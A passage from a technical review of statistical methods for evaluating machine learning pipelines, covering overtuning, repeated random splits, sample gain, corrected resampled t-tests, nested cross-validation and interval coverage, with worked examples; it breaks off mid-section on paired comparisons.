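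Reusing settings can also bias the score. Bouthillier and colleagues explain that settings may suit the split and seeds used in the search better than they suit others. Later runs then do worse than they would have with their own searches, and the average understates the pipeline's performance. Reuse could also inflate the score. Later random splits put some of the search's training and validation examples in the test set, so the settings have been chosen partly for their performance on examples that are supposed to be new. The researchers tuned only two to four settings per task, so this leak was probably small, but it would matter more for a search over many settings or network designs.

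### Can a search overfit its validation data?

A hyperparameter search can also choose poor settings because they happened to score well on the validation data, a problem called overtuning. Bouthillier and colleagues saw slight signs of it in their two BERT tasks. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), it is usually mild, but in about 10% of cases the chosen settings did worse on new data than the default settings or the first ones tried. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) notes that overtuning may appear only after a search has tried many settings, and that researchers have not agreed on a remedy.

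One proposed remedy is to change the validation split during the search. Most searches score every candidate on the same validation examples. If those examples are unusually hard for all the candidates, every score is too low by the same amount and the search still picks the best one. But if the examples are easier for some settings than for others, the search can pick a worse candidate. Similar settings tend to make similar errors, so a range of mediocre learning rates may look good on one validation set while all the best ones look bad.

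In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of giving each candidate hyperparameter setting its own random validation split. When 20% of the data is used for validation, two random validation sets share a fifth of their examples on average. In large samples, reshuffling therefore reduces the correlation between the errors in two candidates' scores to a fifth of its value under a shared split, while each score remains as noisy as before. The best settings are then less likely to all look bad at once, but a single poor setting is more likely to be selected by luck.

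Which effect is larger depends on the task. In theory and in simulations, reshuffling helped when many settings were nearly as good as the best and the validation errors were not too strongly correlated. It hurt when the errors were almost the same for every setting, because a fixed split would then have ranked the settings correctly. It was also more likely to hurt when performance dropped quickly away from the best settings.

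Nagler and colleagues then tuned four methods on real tabular datasets, using 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples for training and validation and 5,000 others to measure performance on new data. Each random search tried 500 settings. With a single validation split per setting, reshuffling gave substantially better final models on average. These models were about as good as those from 5-fold cross-validation, which trains five models per setting instead of one. Reshuffling also helped two Bayesian optimisation methods.

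Reshuffling made little difference to cross-validation. Every candidate is already scored once on every example, so changing the folds hardly changes which examples its score depends on. Reshuffling also usually made results worse on small samples when the measure was log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. All the tasks were two-class problems with tabular data, so the experiments did not test whether reshuffling helps deep networks on images or text.

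Reshuffling also makes the winning validation score less reliable. It makes the errors in the candidates' scores less correlated, so the highest of 500 scores overestimates that candidate's quality by more. A researcher who reshuffles during tuning still needs test examples that the search never used, and has to repeat the search on other splits to find out how much the tuned pipeline's performance depends on the split.

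## How many random splits are worth running?

A researcher who draws a new split and new seeds for every run still has to decide how many runs to do. Averaging over more splits brings the estimate closer to μ(D), the average over all possible splits of the dataset D, but it cannot reduce the gap between μ(D) and the pipeline's expected risk (see the first section).

Bouthillier and colleagues show that the error of their ideal estimator shrinks toward zero as runs are added, but they measure that error against μ(D), so their formula leaves out the gap between μ(D) and performance on new data. An error bar for new data based on this formula would be too short, and each extra run would make it shorter still.

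### The case for stopping at five or ten

Running more splits can reduce the variance of the average score only down to a floor, which depends on how strongly the scores from different splits are correlated. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed approximating this correlation by the test fraction t, the share of the dataset that each split uses for testing.

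To derive this correlation, suppose the loss on an example (its contribution to the error) depends only on the example, not on the training set. Let v be the variance of the loss across examples. The average loss on a test set of m examples has variance v/m. A second random test set contains each of those examples with probability t, so the two sets share tm examples on average. Only the shared examples contribute to the covariance of the two averages, which is therefore tm × v/m², or tv/m. Dividing by the variance v/m gives a correlation of t.

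If one split's score has variance σ², the formula for correlated runs gives the average of K splits a variance of

σ²(t + (1 − t)/K)

With a test fraction of 0.2, the variance of the mean score is 0.36σ² after 5 splits, 0.28σ² after 10 and 0.24σ² after 20, and it never falls below 0.2σ². Going from 5 splits to an unlimited number would reduce the standard deviation by only about a quarter, which supports the common habit of stopping at five or ten.

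For the 150 irises, with 30 flowers in each test set and an accuracy of 95%, the accuracy measured on a single split has a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Averaging five random splits reduces it to 2.4 points, and more splits can't reduce it below 1.8. After 10,000 splits, an error bar based only on the spread between them would be about 0.04 points, which is too small.

Under the same assumption, five-fold cross-validation reaches the floor with five models. It tests every example exactly once, so its average covers the whole dataset and has variance v/n, where n is the number of examples. This equals 0.2σ², the floor that random splits approach but don't reach.

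A smaller test fraction t means more splits are needed to get close to the floor, which is v/n for any t. After 20 splits, the variance is 5% above the floor if half the data is used for testing, 20% above it if a fifth is, and 45% above it if a tenth is. Afendras and Markatou (2015), in *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators*, found that an even division minimises the variance of a split's score for several simple methods and a broad class of loss functions. But the score then describes models trained on only half the data.

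Afendras and Markatou also proposed two rules for choosing K. One is to run enough splits for the floor to make up a chosen share of the total variance. With a correlation of 0.2 and a share of 90%, this takes 36 splits. The other is to stop when the latest split has reduced the variance by less than a chosen percentage. With the same correlation, this takes 8 splits for a threshold of 5% and 19 for a threshold of 1%. So even if the correlation is known, the number of splits depends on how much precision the researcher wants.

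In practice the correlation is unknown, and Afendras and Markatou warn that the test fraction can overestimate or underestimate it. Nadeau and Bengio themselves called the test fraction a "very naive surrogate". They expected it to work when the model changes little from one training set to another, as with simple parametric models and support vector machines, but not for decision trees or nearest neighbours with a small k.

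### Measuring the benefit of extra splits

Eve and colleagues measured how much extra splits help, using what they call the sample gain. This is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of K splits. If 20 splits with 100 test examples each are as precise as one model tested on 800 examples, the sample gain is 8.

Measuring this requires far more data than an ordinary benchmark has, so they took very large datasets and divided each into three parts:

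- a small study set, which stands in for the dataset a researcher would have;
- a very large benchmarking set, which gives each model's error almost exactly;
- an outer set, which supplies extra test examples for the single-split comparison.

They split the study set K times, trained a model on each split, and subtracted the model's error on the benchmarking set from its test score, leaving the test-set noise. They averaged this noise over the K splits, repeated the procedure with many new study sets, and calculated the variance of the averages. Then they tested the model from the first split on more and more examples from the outer set, until its noise had the same variance. The gain from using K splits is the size of this larger test set divided by the size of the original.

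In the main simulation, the target was an exact linear function of five inputs. Each split had 1,000 training and 250 test examples, and the researchers used 1,000 study sets. The table compares the gains for the four methods from the frozen-split test with the gain implied by the test-fraction approximation, 1/(t + (1 − t)/K).

| Method | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
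| Test-fraction approximation | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Ridge regression | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Random features | 3.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The approximation is almost exact for ridge regression. It also works for ExtraTrees, another stable method, but it badly underestimates the gain for the other two methods. For random features, the 95% interval after 200 splits runs from 12.5 to 17.5.

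The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained networks on two real datasets, using 50 study sets and 20 splits of each. The PatchCamelyon task is to detect cancer in the centre of small images of lymph node tissue. Each study set had 500 images, and each split used 300 for training, 100 for choosing the best of 30 epochs and 100 for testing. The Yelp task is to predict a review's star rating from its text, and each study set had 1,250 reviews.

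On PatchCamelyon, the gain after 20 splits was 7.6 for MobileNetV2, 7.8 for DenseNet121, 11.1 for WideResNet101 and 8.6 for a vision transformer that barely learned the task. On Yelp, the gain was 6.1 for Qwen3-0.6B, 7.4 for BERT and 11.1 for XLM-RoBERTa. All of these gains exceed the 4.2 that the approximation predicts.

The estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals that run from 7.9 to 16.7 for the two highest gains and from 4.3 to 9.8 for Qwen. In the researchers' simulations with 50 study sets, the 95% intervals contained the reference value only about 90% of the time, and the estimates were typically 3–14% too high. The evidence that extra splits help more than expected is therefore strong for the networks as a group but weak for Qwen alone.

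Repeated five-fold cross-validation and random splits gave similar gains after 20 models. After five models, cross-validation had a higher estimated gain for all three convolutional networks tested (3.9–6.3, compared with 3.2–4.4 for random splits), although the intervals overlapped. Five-fold cross-validation is therefore probably the better choice for a researcher who can train only five models.

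### Why unstable methods gain more

Suppose two splits both put the same example in the test set. Ridge regression produces nearly the same model both times and makes nearly the same error, so the second test adds almost no information. A small neural network may get the example wrong the first time and right the second, so averaging the two results gives a better estimate of how often the network fails on that example.

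Let ρ_e be the correlation between two models' losses on examples that neither of them trained on. Nadeau and Bengio's approximation amounts to assuming that ρ_e is 1. Eve and colleagues multiply ρ_e by the test fraction and call the result the redundancy, ω = tρ_e. The gain is then approximately

K / (1 + (K − 1)ω)

With 20 splits, this is about 4.2 if ω is 0.2 and about 10 if ω is 0.05. More splits cannot raise it above 1/ω, which is 5 when ω is 0.2 and 20 when ω is 0.05.

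For a well-trained image classifier, Jordan's CIFAR-10 results imply a ρ_e of about 0.6, since a new seed caused about 40% of the binomial variance. If models trained on different splits were as similar as models trained with different seeds, a test fraction of 0.2 would make ω 0.12. The gain would then be about 6 after 20 splits and could not exceed 8.3 with any number of splits.

The formula also explains how random splits of 1,250 examples could match a single test set of about 3,700, as they did for random features. The single test set evaluates only one model, whose errors partly reflect chance in its training. Testing that model on more examples does not show how other models from the same pipeline would err, whereas 200 splits average over 200 models. A high gain does not necessarily mean a precise score, because the gain is relative to the method's own single-split result, which may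 have been very noisy.

Tuning inside each split can make the models differ more. For the small neural network, a grid search raised the gain after 20 splits from 6.8 to 14.2, because it chose different architectures on different splits. For ExtraTrees, it chose nearly the same settings every time, and the gain fell only slightly, from 4.3 to 3.8.

Large gains were uncommon in a broader set of simulations. Eve and colleagues pre-registered a test with 243 combinations of method, type of data, noise level and training size. Only about 13% of the runs came from combinations with a gain of at least 7 after 20 splits, and most of these used a single decision tree. In 70% of the combinations, ω was between 0.15 and 0.20, where the formula gives a gain of 4.2–5.2. One likely reason is that these simulations, unlike the main simulation, added random noise to the values the models had to predict.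 An example with unusually large noise is hard for every model, which raises ρ_e.

### Predicting the gain after three splits

A researcher can estimate ω without extra data. Three random splits give three pairs of models. For each pair, the researcher calculates the correlation between the two models' losses on the examples that were in both test sets. The estimate of ω is the average of these correlations times the test fraction. With 500 examples and test sets of 100, two test sets share about 20 examples.

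When the researchers averaged ω over many study sets, it predicted the gain well, with a rank correlation of −0.81 across 663 simulated combinations and −0.90 across 36 combinations of network, training size and metric on PatchCamelyon. But a researcher normally has only one study set, and ω calculated from a single set is a much less reliable predictor. Across the 12,150 individual runs of the pre-registered test, its rank correlation with the gain after 200 splits was only −0.36, partly because most of the combinations had similar gains.

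A single reading is more useful for deciding to stop than for deciding to continue. Among the third of runs with the highest readings, none came from a combination with a gain of 8 or more after 20 splits. Among the third with the lowest readings, only about a third came from combinations with a gain of 7 or more. Waiting for five splits reduces the noise in the reading by about a third.

The rule works poorly for very small datasets. With fewer than about 20 training examples, two test sets often share too few examples to calculate a correlation. The formula also overestimates the gain, because test examples in one split are training examples in others, which links the errors across splits in a way that ω does not capture. With 5 or 10 training examples, 20 splits gave gains of only 2.2 to 4.0.

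The rule also doesn't work for every metric. AUC, for instance, depends on how a model ranks pairs of examples, so individual examples have no loss to correlate. R², a common score for regression, has a similar problem because it divides each split's error by the variance of that split's test targets. The sample gain is still defined for both metrics, but measuring it requires the large extra datasets that most researchers don't have.

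### What sample gain leaves out

Because of the subtraction, the sample gain measures only the reduction in test-set noise. Repeated splits may reduce training variation much less, because with a test fraction of 0.2, any two training sets share about 80% of their examples. If the dataset is a poor sample to learn from, all the models will be worse than usual. Eve and colleagues report that the covariance between raw scores from different splits is typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as the covariance after the subtraction. In the simulations, part of that difference arises because each study set had its own linear function to learn, and some functions produce larger errors than others.

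Suppose a single split's score has a variance of 1, with 0.8 from test-set noise and 0.2 from training variation. If 20 splits have a sample gain of 10 and model quality has a correlation of 0.8 across splits, the noise contributes 0.08 and the training variation contributes 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2/20), or about 0.16. The total variance falls from 1 to about 0.24, a factor of about four rather than ten.

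The authors also note that their real-data experiments cover only two domains because they needed very large benchmarking sets. Their simulations include random errors in the target values but not systematic ones, such as those from automatic labelling rules. With systematic errors, repeated splits would give a more precise estimate of how well a method agrees with the flawed labels.

The researchers also split the PatchCamelyon patches at random, although many come from the same scan. The gains therefore apply to new patches of the same kind, not to new patients.

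### What current benchmarks do

Many applied studies still use a single split. Fewer than 14% of 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare reportedly used cross-validation, according to Kolasa and colleagues' analysis of reviews, cited by Eve and colleagues.

Benchmarks for tabular data, where training takes less compute, use more splits. *TabArena* (2025) repeats three-fold cross-validation ten times on datasets with fewer than 2,500 examples and three times on larger ones, on the grounds that randomness matters less as datasets grow. That makes 30 splits for a small dataset and 9 for a large one. According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), the benchmark fixes the splits in advance, so every method gets the same ones.

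The reason given is sound for the total amount of noise, which does fall with the size of the dataset. But how much the repeats reduce it depends on the method. One pass of three-fold cross-validation tests every example once, and R passes test it with R different models. By the same reasoning as before, R passes multiply the noise variance of one pass by about

ρ_e + (1 − ρ_e)/R

For a very stable method, ρ_e is close to 1 and the extra passes barely reduce the noise variance. If ρ_e is 0.6, three passes reduce it by 27% and ten by 36%. If ρ_e is 0.25, the reductions are 50% and 68%. When a benchmark compares many methods on the same splits, the number of passes can't be ideal for each method, so it makes sense to run enough for the unstable ones. *TabArena* also combines results from 51 datasets, which averages out some of the noise in each.

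The redundancy rule would not have helped the makers of *TabArena* much. *Position* (2026) notes that *TabArena* scores its 30 two-class datasets by AUC, which does not give each example its own loss. The makers could calculate ω from a metric that does, but the result would only be a guess at the gain for AUC.

### A worked budget

Suppose a laboratory has 500 labelled scans, each from a different patient, and expects an accuracy of about 80%. It uses 100 scans for testing in each split, and each run takes half an hour, including tuning. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points for the test-set noise of a single split.

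The laboratory runs three stratified splits. Stratifying requires no extra training and sometimes helps. In Eve and colleagues' experiments, it made little difference to the convolutional networks but halved the single-split variance in accuracy for the vision transformer that barely learned.

ω is 0.08 if the losses on shared scans have a correlation of 0.4, and 0.19 if the correlation is 0.95. The table shows the standard deviation of the test-set noise in both cases.

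| Random splits | Computing time | Noise if ω = 0.08 | Noise if ω = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 hours | 2.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 5 hours | 1.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 10 hours | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 25 hours | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 200 | 100 hours | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| No limit | – | 1.1 points | 1.7 points |

If ω is 0.08, running 20 splits overnight is reasonable. Another 180 splits would take 90 hours and remove only about a quarter of a point of noise. The estimate of ω is rough because it comes from about 60 comparisons, but a true value of 0.06 or 0.10 wouldn't change the decision, since the noise after 20 splits would be 1.3 or 1.5 points.

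If ω is 0.19, the laboratory gains little from more random splits. One pass of five-fold cross-validation would bring the noise to about 1.8 points in two and a half hours. It would take 50 random splits, and 25 hours, to reach roughly the same level.

Extra splits cannot reduce the noise below about one point in either case, and training variation adds to that. To halve the noise with the same number of splits, the laboratory would need four times as much data, which means another 1,500 labelled scans.

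## How wide is the error bar when splits share data?

Suppose the laboratory with 500 scans compares two networks. It trains both on the same ten random 80-20 splits and subtracts network B's accuracy from network A's on each. The ten differences average 1.0 point in A's favour and have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The usual standard error of an average of K values is

s / √K

where s is the standard deviation of the values. Here it is 0.38 points. Dividing the average difference by its standard error gives the t statistic, which is 2.6. If the networks were equally good, ten independent differences would give a t statistic beyond ±2.26 only 5% of the time, so A's lead looks significant.

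With 100 splits and the same average and spread, the standard error falls to 0.12 points and t rises to 8.3. But the laboratory still has the same 500 scans. If they happen to suit network A, A will lead on most splits, and further splits will only measure that lucky lead more precisely. With enough splits, any difference becomes significant. At the same spread, a lead of 0.1 points would become significant after about 550 splits.

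### Dietterich's five tests

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) compared five tests by how often they find a difference between two equally good methods (the false-positive rate) and how often they detect a real difference (the power).

| Test | Trainings per method | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of two proportions | 1 | High false-positive rate in some situations |
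| Paired t-test on repeated random splits | 1 per split | High false-positive rate in some situations |
| Paired t-test on ten-fold cross-validation | 10 | Most powerful, but somewhat too many false positives |
| McNemar's test | 1 | Acceptable false-positive rate |
| 5×2 cross-validation test | 10 | Acceptable false-positive rate, slightly more power than McNemar's test |

The laboratory's calculation is the paired t-test on repeated random splits, one of two tests that Dietterich said researchers should never use. He recommended McNemar's test when researchers can train a method only once and the 5×2 test when they can train it ten times, the latter partly because it directly measures the variation due to the training set.

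In the 5×2 test, the researcher splits the dataset into random halves five times. Each time, both methods train on one half and predict the other, and then the halves swap roles. This gives two differences in performance between the methods, d₁ and d₂. The two training sets share no examples, and neither do the two test sets, so (d₁ − d₂)²/2 gives a rough estimate of the variance of a single difference. The t statistic is the first of the ten differences divided by the square root of the average of the five variance estimates. It is significant at the 5% level if it is above 2.57 or below −2.57.

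Suppose the five pairs of differences are (1.4, 0.6), (0.9, 1.5), (1.8, 0.2), (0.7, 1.1) and (1.2, 0.6). The variance estimates average 0.408, which has a square root of 0.64, so t is 1.4/0.64, or 2.2, and the result is not significant. If the researcher had drawn the third pair first, t would have been 1.8/0.64, or 2.8, and the result would have been significant with the same ten differences.

In *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, Alpaydin (1999) noticed that the original test's result could depend on factors that should not matter, such as the order of the differences, and proposed a test that uses all ten differences. It divides the sum of their squares by twice the sum of the five variance estimates. In the example this gives 3.0 in any order, well below the threshold of 4.7. In Alpaydin's simulations, the combined test had fewer false positives and more power than the original. Both tests compare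 methods trained on only half the data.

### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio kept the repeated random splits and changed the standard error. Let σ² be the variance of the difference on one split, across datasets as well as splits, and let ρ be the correlation between the differences on two splits. By the formula for correlated runs, the average over K splits has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

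The researcher doesn't know σ², and the observed spread s underestimates it. The squared spread s² is half the average squared gap between pairs of differences. Whatever raises or lowers all the differences together cancels in those gaps, so s² estimates only σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the true variance of the average by this quantity gives the factor that should multiply s²:

1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ)

The usual formula includes only the first term. Nadeau and Bengio approximate ρ by the test fraction, as in the previous section, which makes ρ/(1 − ρ) equal to the test size divided by the training size. The corrected standard error is therefore

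s × √(1/K + test size/training size)

The derivation requires every pair of splits to have the same correlation. Afendras and Markatou proved that this holds for any loss with finite variance.

For 80-20 splits the second term is 20/80, or 0.25. The table applies both formulas to the laboratory's result.

| Splits | Usual standard error | Usual t | Corrected standard error | Corrected t | t needed at the 5% level |
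|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 2.26 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 8.3 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 0 | No limit | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.96 |

After the correction, A's lead is no longer significant, and more splits with the same average and spread could not make it significant. The 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points with 10 splits and from −0.2 to 2.2 points with 100.

By the same algebra, if the two networks are equally good and ρ is 0.2, the variance of the uncorrected t statistic is 1 + K/4 times what the test assumes. For normally distributed differences, about 26% of comparisons would then be significant with 10 splits and about 70% with 100, instead of 5%. In Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, their own tests did not tend to give too many false positives and had good power.

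The accuracy of the correction depends on the approximation of ρ. An example affects the average score through its own error when it is in a test set and through its effect on the models that train on it. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows that the correction is exact in large samples if the second effect is negligible. This happens when a model is trained to minimise the same loss that the researcher reports, as when logistic regression is both fitted and scored with log loss. In other cases, such as a network trained on log loss and scored by accuracy, the corrected error bar can be too short or too long. For unstable networks, the lower correlation in test-set noise that Eve and colleagues measured would make it too long, while the similarity of the training sets can make it too short.

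### Can one run of cross-validation measure its own error?

For K-fold cross-validation on n examples, researchers often estimate the standard error as the standard deviation of the individual errors divided by √n. Bates and colleagues simulated a case in which this estimate is too small. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients to 90 examples with 1,000 inputs, only four of which mattered. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide, because the true variance was about 2.65 times the estimate.

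No two errors need to be strongly correlated for this to happen. Let a₁ be the variance of one example's error, a₂ the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between errors in different folds. The average error then has variance

a₁/n + ((n/K − 1)/n) × a₂ + ((n − n/K)/n) × a₃

The usual standard error includes only a₁/n, so it ignores correlation between errors. With 90 examples, each error can be correlated with 89 others, so an average correlation of just under 0.02 is enough to multiply the variance by 2.65.

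In 2004, Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimate computed from a single run of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for this variance under every possible data distribution. The obstacle is the unknown expected error, μ. The average of the squared errors estimates a₁ + μ², the average product of two errors in the same fold estimates a₂ + μ², and the average product of two errors in different folds estimates a₃ + μ². To get the right amounts of a₁, a₂ and a₃, a researcher has to weight these averages as in the formula above. Those weights add up to 1, so the result is the variance plus μ². Removing μ² would require weights that add up to 0. So if all the errors in a run are high, the researcher can't tell whether the pipeline is poor or the errors were high together by chance.

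Repeated random splitting has the same problem. Eve and colleagues cite a similar proof for it by Nadeau and Bengio, which covers every estimate calculated from the test losses and their squares and products.

These results rule out an estimate that is exactly right on average for all data and all methods. Researchers can still use estimates with a small or cautious bias, as the corrected t-test does, or estimates that rely on further assumptions, such as that replacing one training example hardly changes the model. They can also get more information by training more models than one run of cross-validation requires.

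### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues took the last route. They first had to decide which error an interval should contain, because in linear regression, cross-validation, a single split and the bootstrap all estimate the average error over training sets more closely than the error of the model at hand, as the first section described. If the numbers of examples and inputs grow together, the correlation between the estimate and the model's own error falls to zero, but with few inputs and many examples, the average error and the model's own error are nearly equal. They still designed their intervals to contain the model's own error, because they had found a way to measure how far cross-validation tends to be from it.

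Their scheme, nested cross-validation, works as follows:

1. Set aside one of the K folds, train on the rest, and average the model's errors on the fold set aside.
2. Run cross-validation with K − 1 folds inside the rest, and average those errors too.
3. Square the gap between the two averages, and subtract the estimated sampling variance of the first one.
4. Do this for every fold and for many random partitions, and average the results.

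The gap in step 3 combines the inner cross-validation's error in estimating the model's true error with the sampling error from testing on a finite held-out fold. These two errors are uncorrelated because the held-out fold played no part in training, so their mean squares add. Subtracting the sampling variance therefore leaves the mean squared error of cross-validation, including the effect of the correlations that the usual formula ignores. The scheme then multiplies the result by (K − 1)/K because the inner cross-validation used a slightly smaller dataset.

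The square root of this number replaces the usual standard error. According to the formulas Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues set out, the replacement is at least as large as the usual standard error and at most √K times as large. The scheme also shifts the interval to allow for the smaller training sets.

Each random partition requires K² trainings, so ten folds and 200 partitions require 20,000. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) addresses this computational burden for one family of models. The full scheme still takes too much computation to be practical for most neural networks.

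### Which intervals hold up in practice?

Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which an interval contains the true value, so a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Poor coverage can mean that the intervals are too narrow or centred on the wrong value. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) recommends checking coverage first and width second, since a narrow interval is useful only if it is reliable.

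Standard cross-validation intervals have poor coverage. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested 95% intervals on 1,833 datasets with three common methods and found average coverage of about 55%. Using a t distribution instead of a normal distribution, to allow for the small number of folds, raised coverage to 70.4%. The intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 1.7, close to the 1.6 in Bates and colleagues' simulation.

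Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 ways of constructing intervals on 19 tabular problems, using more than 135 years of processor time. One problem came from a physics simulation with 11 million examples. They generated the data for the other 18, so they could draw as many fresh datasets as they needed. For each combination of problem, learning method and dataset size (100 to 10,000 examples), they usually drew 500 datasets, constructed an interval from each, and checked the intervals against errors measured on 100,000 further examples.

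They first eliminated methods whose average coverage was more than 10 points too low or whose intervals were about twice as wide as necessary. Later checks left five candidates:

- A single split with 90% of the data for training. Coverage was about 4 points too low on average, and the intervals were wide because the test set was small.
- The standard K-fold interval. It was narrow, and its coverage was generally good but somewhat too low. It did badly with decision trees, and more folds made this worse.
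- The corrected resampled t-test, turned into an interval.
- Nested cross-validation.
- Conservative-Z, Nadeau and Bengio's other proposal.

Conservative-Z repeatedly cuts the dataset into two halves, runs random splits within each half, and compares the two average scores. The halves share no examples, so half the squared difference between their averages estimates the variance of an average computed on half the data. The full dataset should give a less variable average, so the interval is conservative.

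These were the final recommendations, with the number of trainings that each requires:

| Data | Method | Trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 examples | Nested cross-validation, 5 folds, 25 partitions | 625 |
| Up to about 100 examples | Conservative-Z, 25 halvings, 10 splits per half | 510 |
| More | Corrected resampled t, 25 random 90-10 splits | 25 |
| More | Conservative-Z, 10 halvings, 5 splits per half | 105 |

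On larger datasets, Conservative-Z had slightly better coverage than the corrected t-test, but its intervals were somewhat wider and it needed about four times as many trainings. The corrected t-test is the practical choice for most researchers. Nested cross-validation with only three partitions did noticeably worse on tuned neural networks.

The 90-10 ratio matters because the models should be nearly as good as one trained on all the data. When a third of the data was held out, intervals for decision trees and random forests were centred on too high an error, and their coverage fell as the datasets grew. Intervals from 5×2 cross-validation, which trains on half the data, had the same problem with random forests. For a stable method and 25 splits, the test-fraction approximation implies that the interval is only about 8% wider with 90-10 splits than with 80-20 splits.

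All the methods' intervals contained the error of the trained model about as often as the average error over training sets, so the choice between the two targets hardly affected the error bar for these tabular problems. But the main results exclude three problems with extreme outliers or highly correlated inputs, on which every method did very poorly. The study did not include images or text, and even the best intervals tended to do worse when training and tuning involved more randomness.

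### Does it help to use more folds or repeat them?

O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance of a cross-validated score into sampling variance, which comes from the dataset, and split noise, which comes from the random assignment of examples to splits. K-fold cross-validation uses every example equally often for training and equally often for testing. According to their theory, its split noise is therefore negligible in large samples for most methods, and its variance hardly depends on the number of folds, K. Under further conditions that they consider typical, testing one example at a time gives the lowest variance of all. This contradicts the belief, which sometimes leads researchers to avoid large K, that more overlap between training sets makes the estimate more variable.

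AUC is an exception because it depends on pairs of one positive and one negative example. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation uses only pairs within the same fold, so more folds mean fewer pairs. In one set of simulations, five folds gave a less variable AUC than ten.

Repeating K-fold cross-validation does not produce an error bar either, because the spread between repetitions measures split noise alone.

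O'Connell and Speiser also measured the effect of examples on the models trained on them, which the usual standard error omits. They used a simple smoothing method and the Brier score, the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. Leaving aside smaller corrections, this effect made up 45% of the variance, so a standard error without it would be about a quarter too small. They tested the theory on one simple method with two inputs. The theory treats training seeds as fixed or averaged out, so for a neural network, variation between seeds would add to the variance.

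### Bootstrap samples or random splits?

Bouthillier and colleagues preferred out-of-bootstrap evaluation to cross-validation in 2021, partly because it let them choose the number of runs. That is a good argument against plain K-fold cross-validation, but repeated random splitting also allows any number of runs.

Their other reason was that bootstrap samples better imitate independent datasets, and O'Connell and Speiser's formulas support this. To a first approximation, redrawing a full-size bootstrap sample changes model quality as much as collecting a new dataset of the same size would. Random 80-20 splits reproduce only about a fifth of that variance, because any two training sets share most of their examples. The bootstrap was a sensible choice for the 2021 study, which set out to measure how much each source of variation moves the score.

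The bootstrap is less suitable for estimating how well a pipeline performs, because each model trains on fewer distinct examples: about 316 of the 500 scans, compared with 450 in a 90-10 split. A method that needs a lot of data will lose more performance than its rival. The repeated examples also complicate tuning, because copies of the same scan can end up in both the training and validation data if the researcher takes the validation set from the bootstrap sample.

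Bootstrap runs are not independent either. Each test pool contains about 37% of the dataset, so two pools share about 37% of their examples. The reasoning used for random splits gives a correction factor of roughly 1/K + 0.37/0.63, or 1/K + 0.58. After 100 runs, the usual standard error would be too small by a factor of about 7.7, compared with 5.1 for random 80-20 splits.

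## When do the results show that one method is better?

An error bar shows how uncertain the difference between two methods is. Before claiming that method A beats method B, a researcher also has to decide how large and how certain the difference must be. Bouthillier and colleagues describe the usual practice in deep learning as comparing average scores and declaring a winner if the gap exceeds a threshold that researchers often leave unstated. In 2021 they proposed counting how often A beats B instead.

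### The 2021 rule

The probability of outperforming, P(A>B), is the chance that A scores higher than B in one randomly drawn run. To estimate it, the researcher runs both methods k times and calculates the share of runs that A wins:

P(A>B) ≈ (number of runs in which A scores higher) / k

If the methods are equally good and never tie, the true value is 0.5. Bouthillier and colleagues want a result to be both significant, meaning that chance does not readily explain it, and meaningful, meaning that A could plausibly win at least a share γ of runs. They think each research community should set γ for itself, and they suggest 0.75. The rule works as follows:

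1. Run A and B on the same N splits with the same seeds, and record the winner of each pair of runs.
2. Draw N of these pairs at random with replacement and calculate A's share of wins. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Sort the shares and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% percentile-bootstrap interval.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower bound is above 0.5 and the upper bound is above γ.

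The table applies the rule to three invented results.

| A's wins | Share | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 29 | 66% | 48% to 83% | No conclusion |
| 20 of 29 | 69% | 52% to 86% | A is better |
| 345 of 500 | 69% | 65% to 73% | Significant, but too small to matter |

A can therefore pass by winning 69% of the runs even though γ is 75%, and fail with the same share over more runs, because only the upper bound has to exceed γ. Passing means only that the runs are compatible with a meaningful difference. To establish that A wins at least 75% of the time, a researcher would need the lower bound to be above 75%, which takes 26 wins out of 29.

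The formula also counts a tie as a loss for A. If two identical methods tie in 10% of runs, each wins only 45%. Ties are common on small test sets, where few scores are possible. Happ, Bathke and Brunner (2018), in *Optimal Sample Size Planning for the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-Test*, use a version of this probability that counts each tie as half a win, so identical methods get 0.5.

### What pairing does

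Giving both methods the same splits and seeds is called pairing. If the two methods' scores have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

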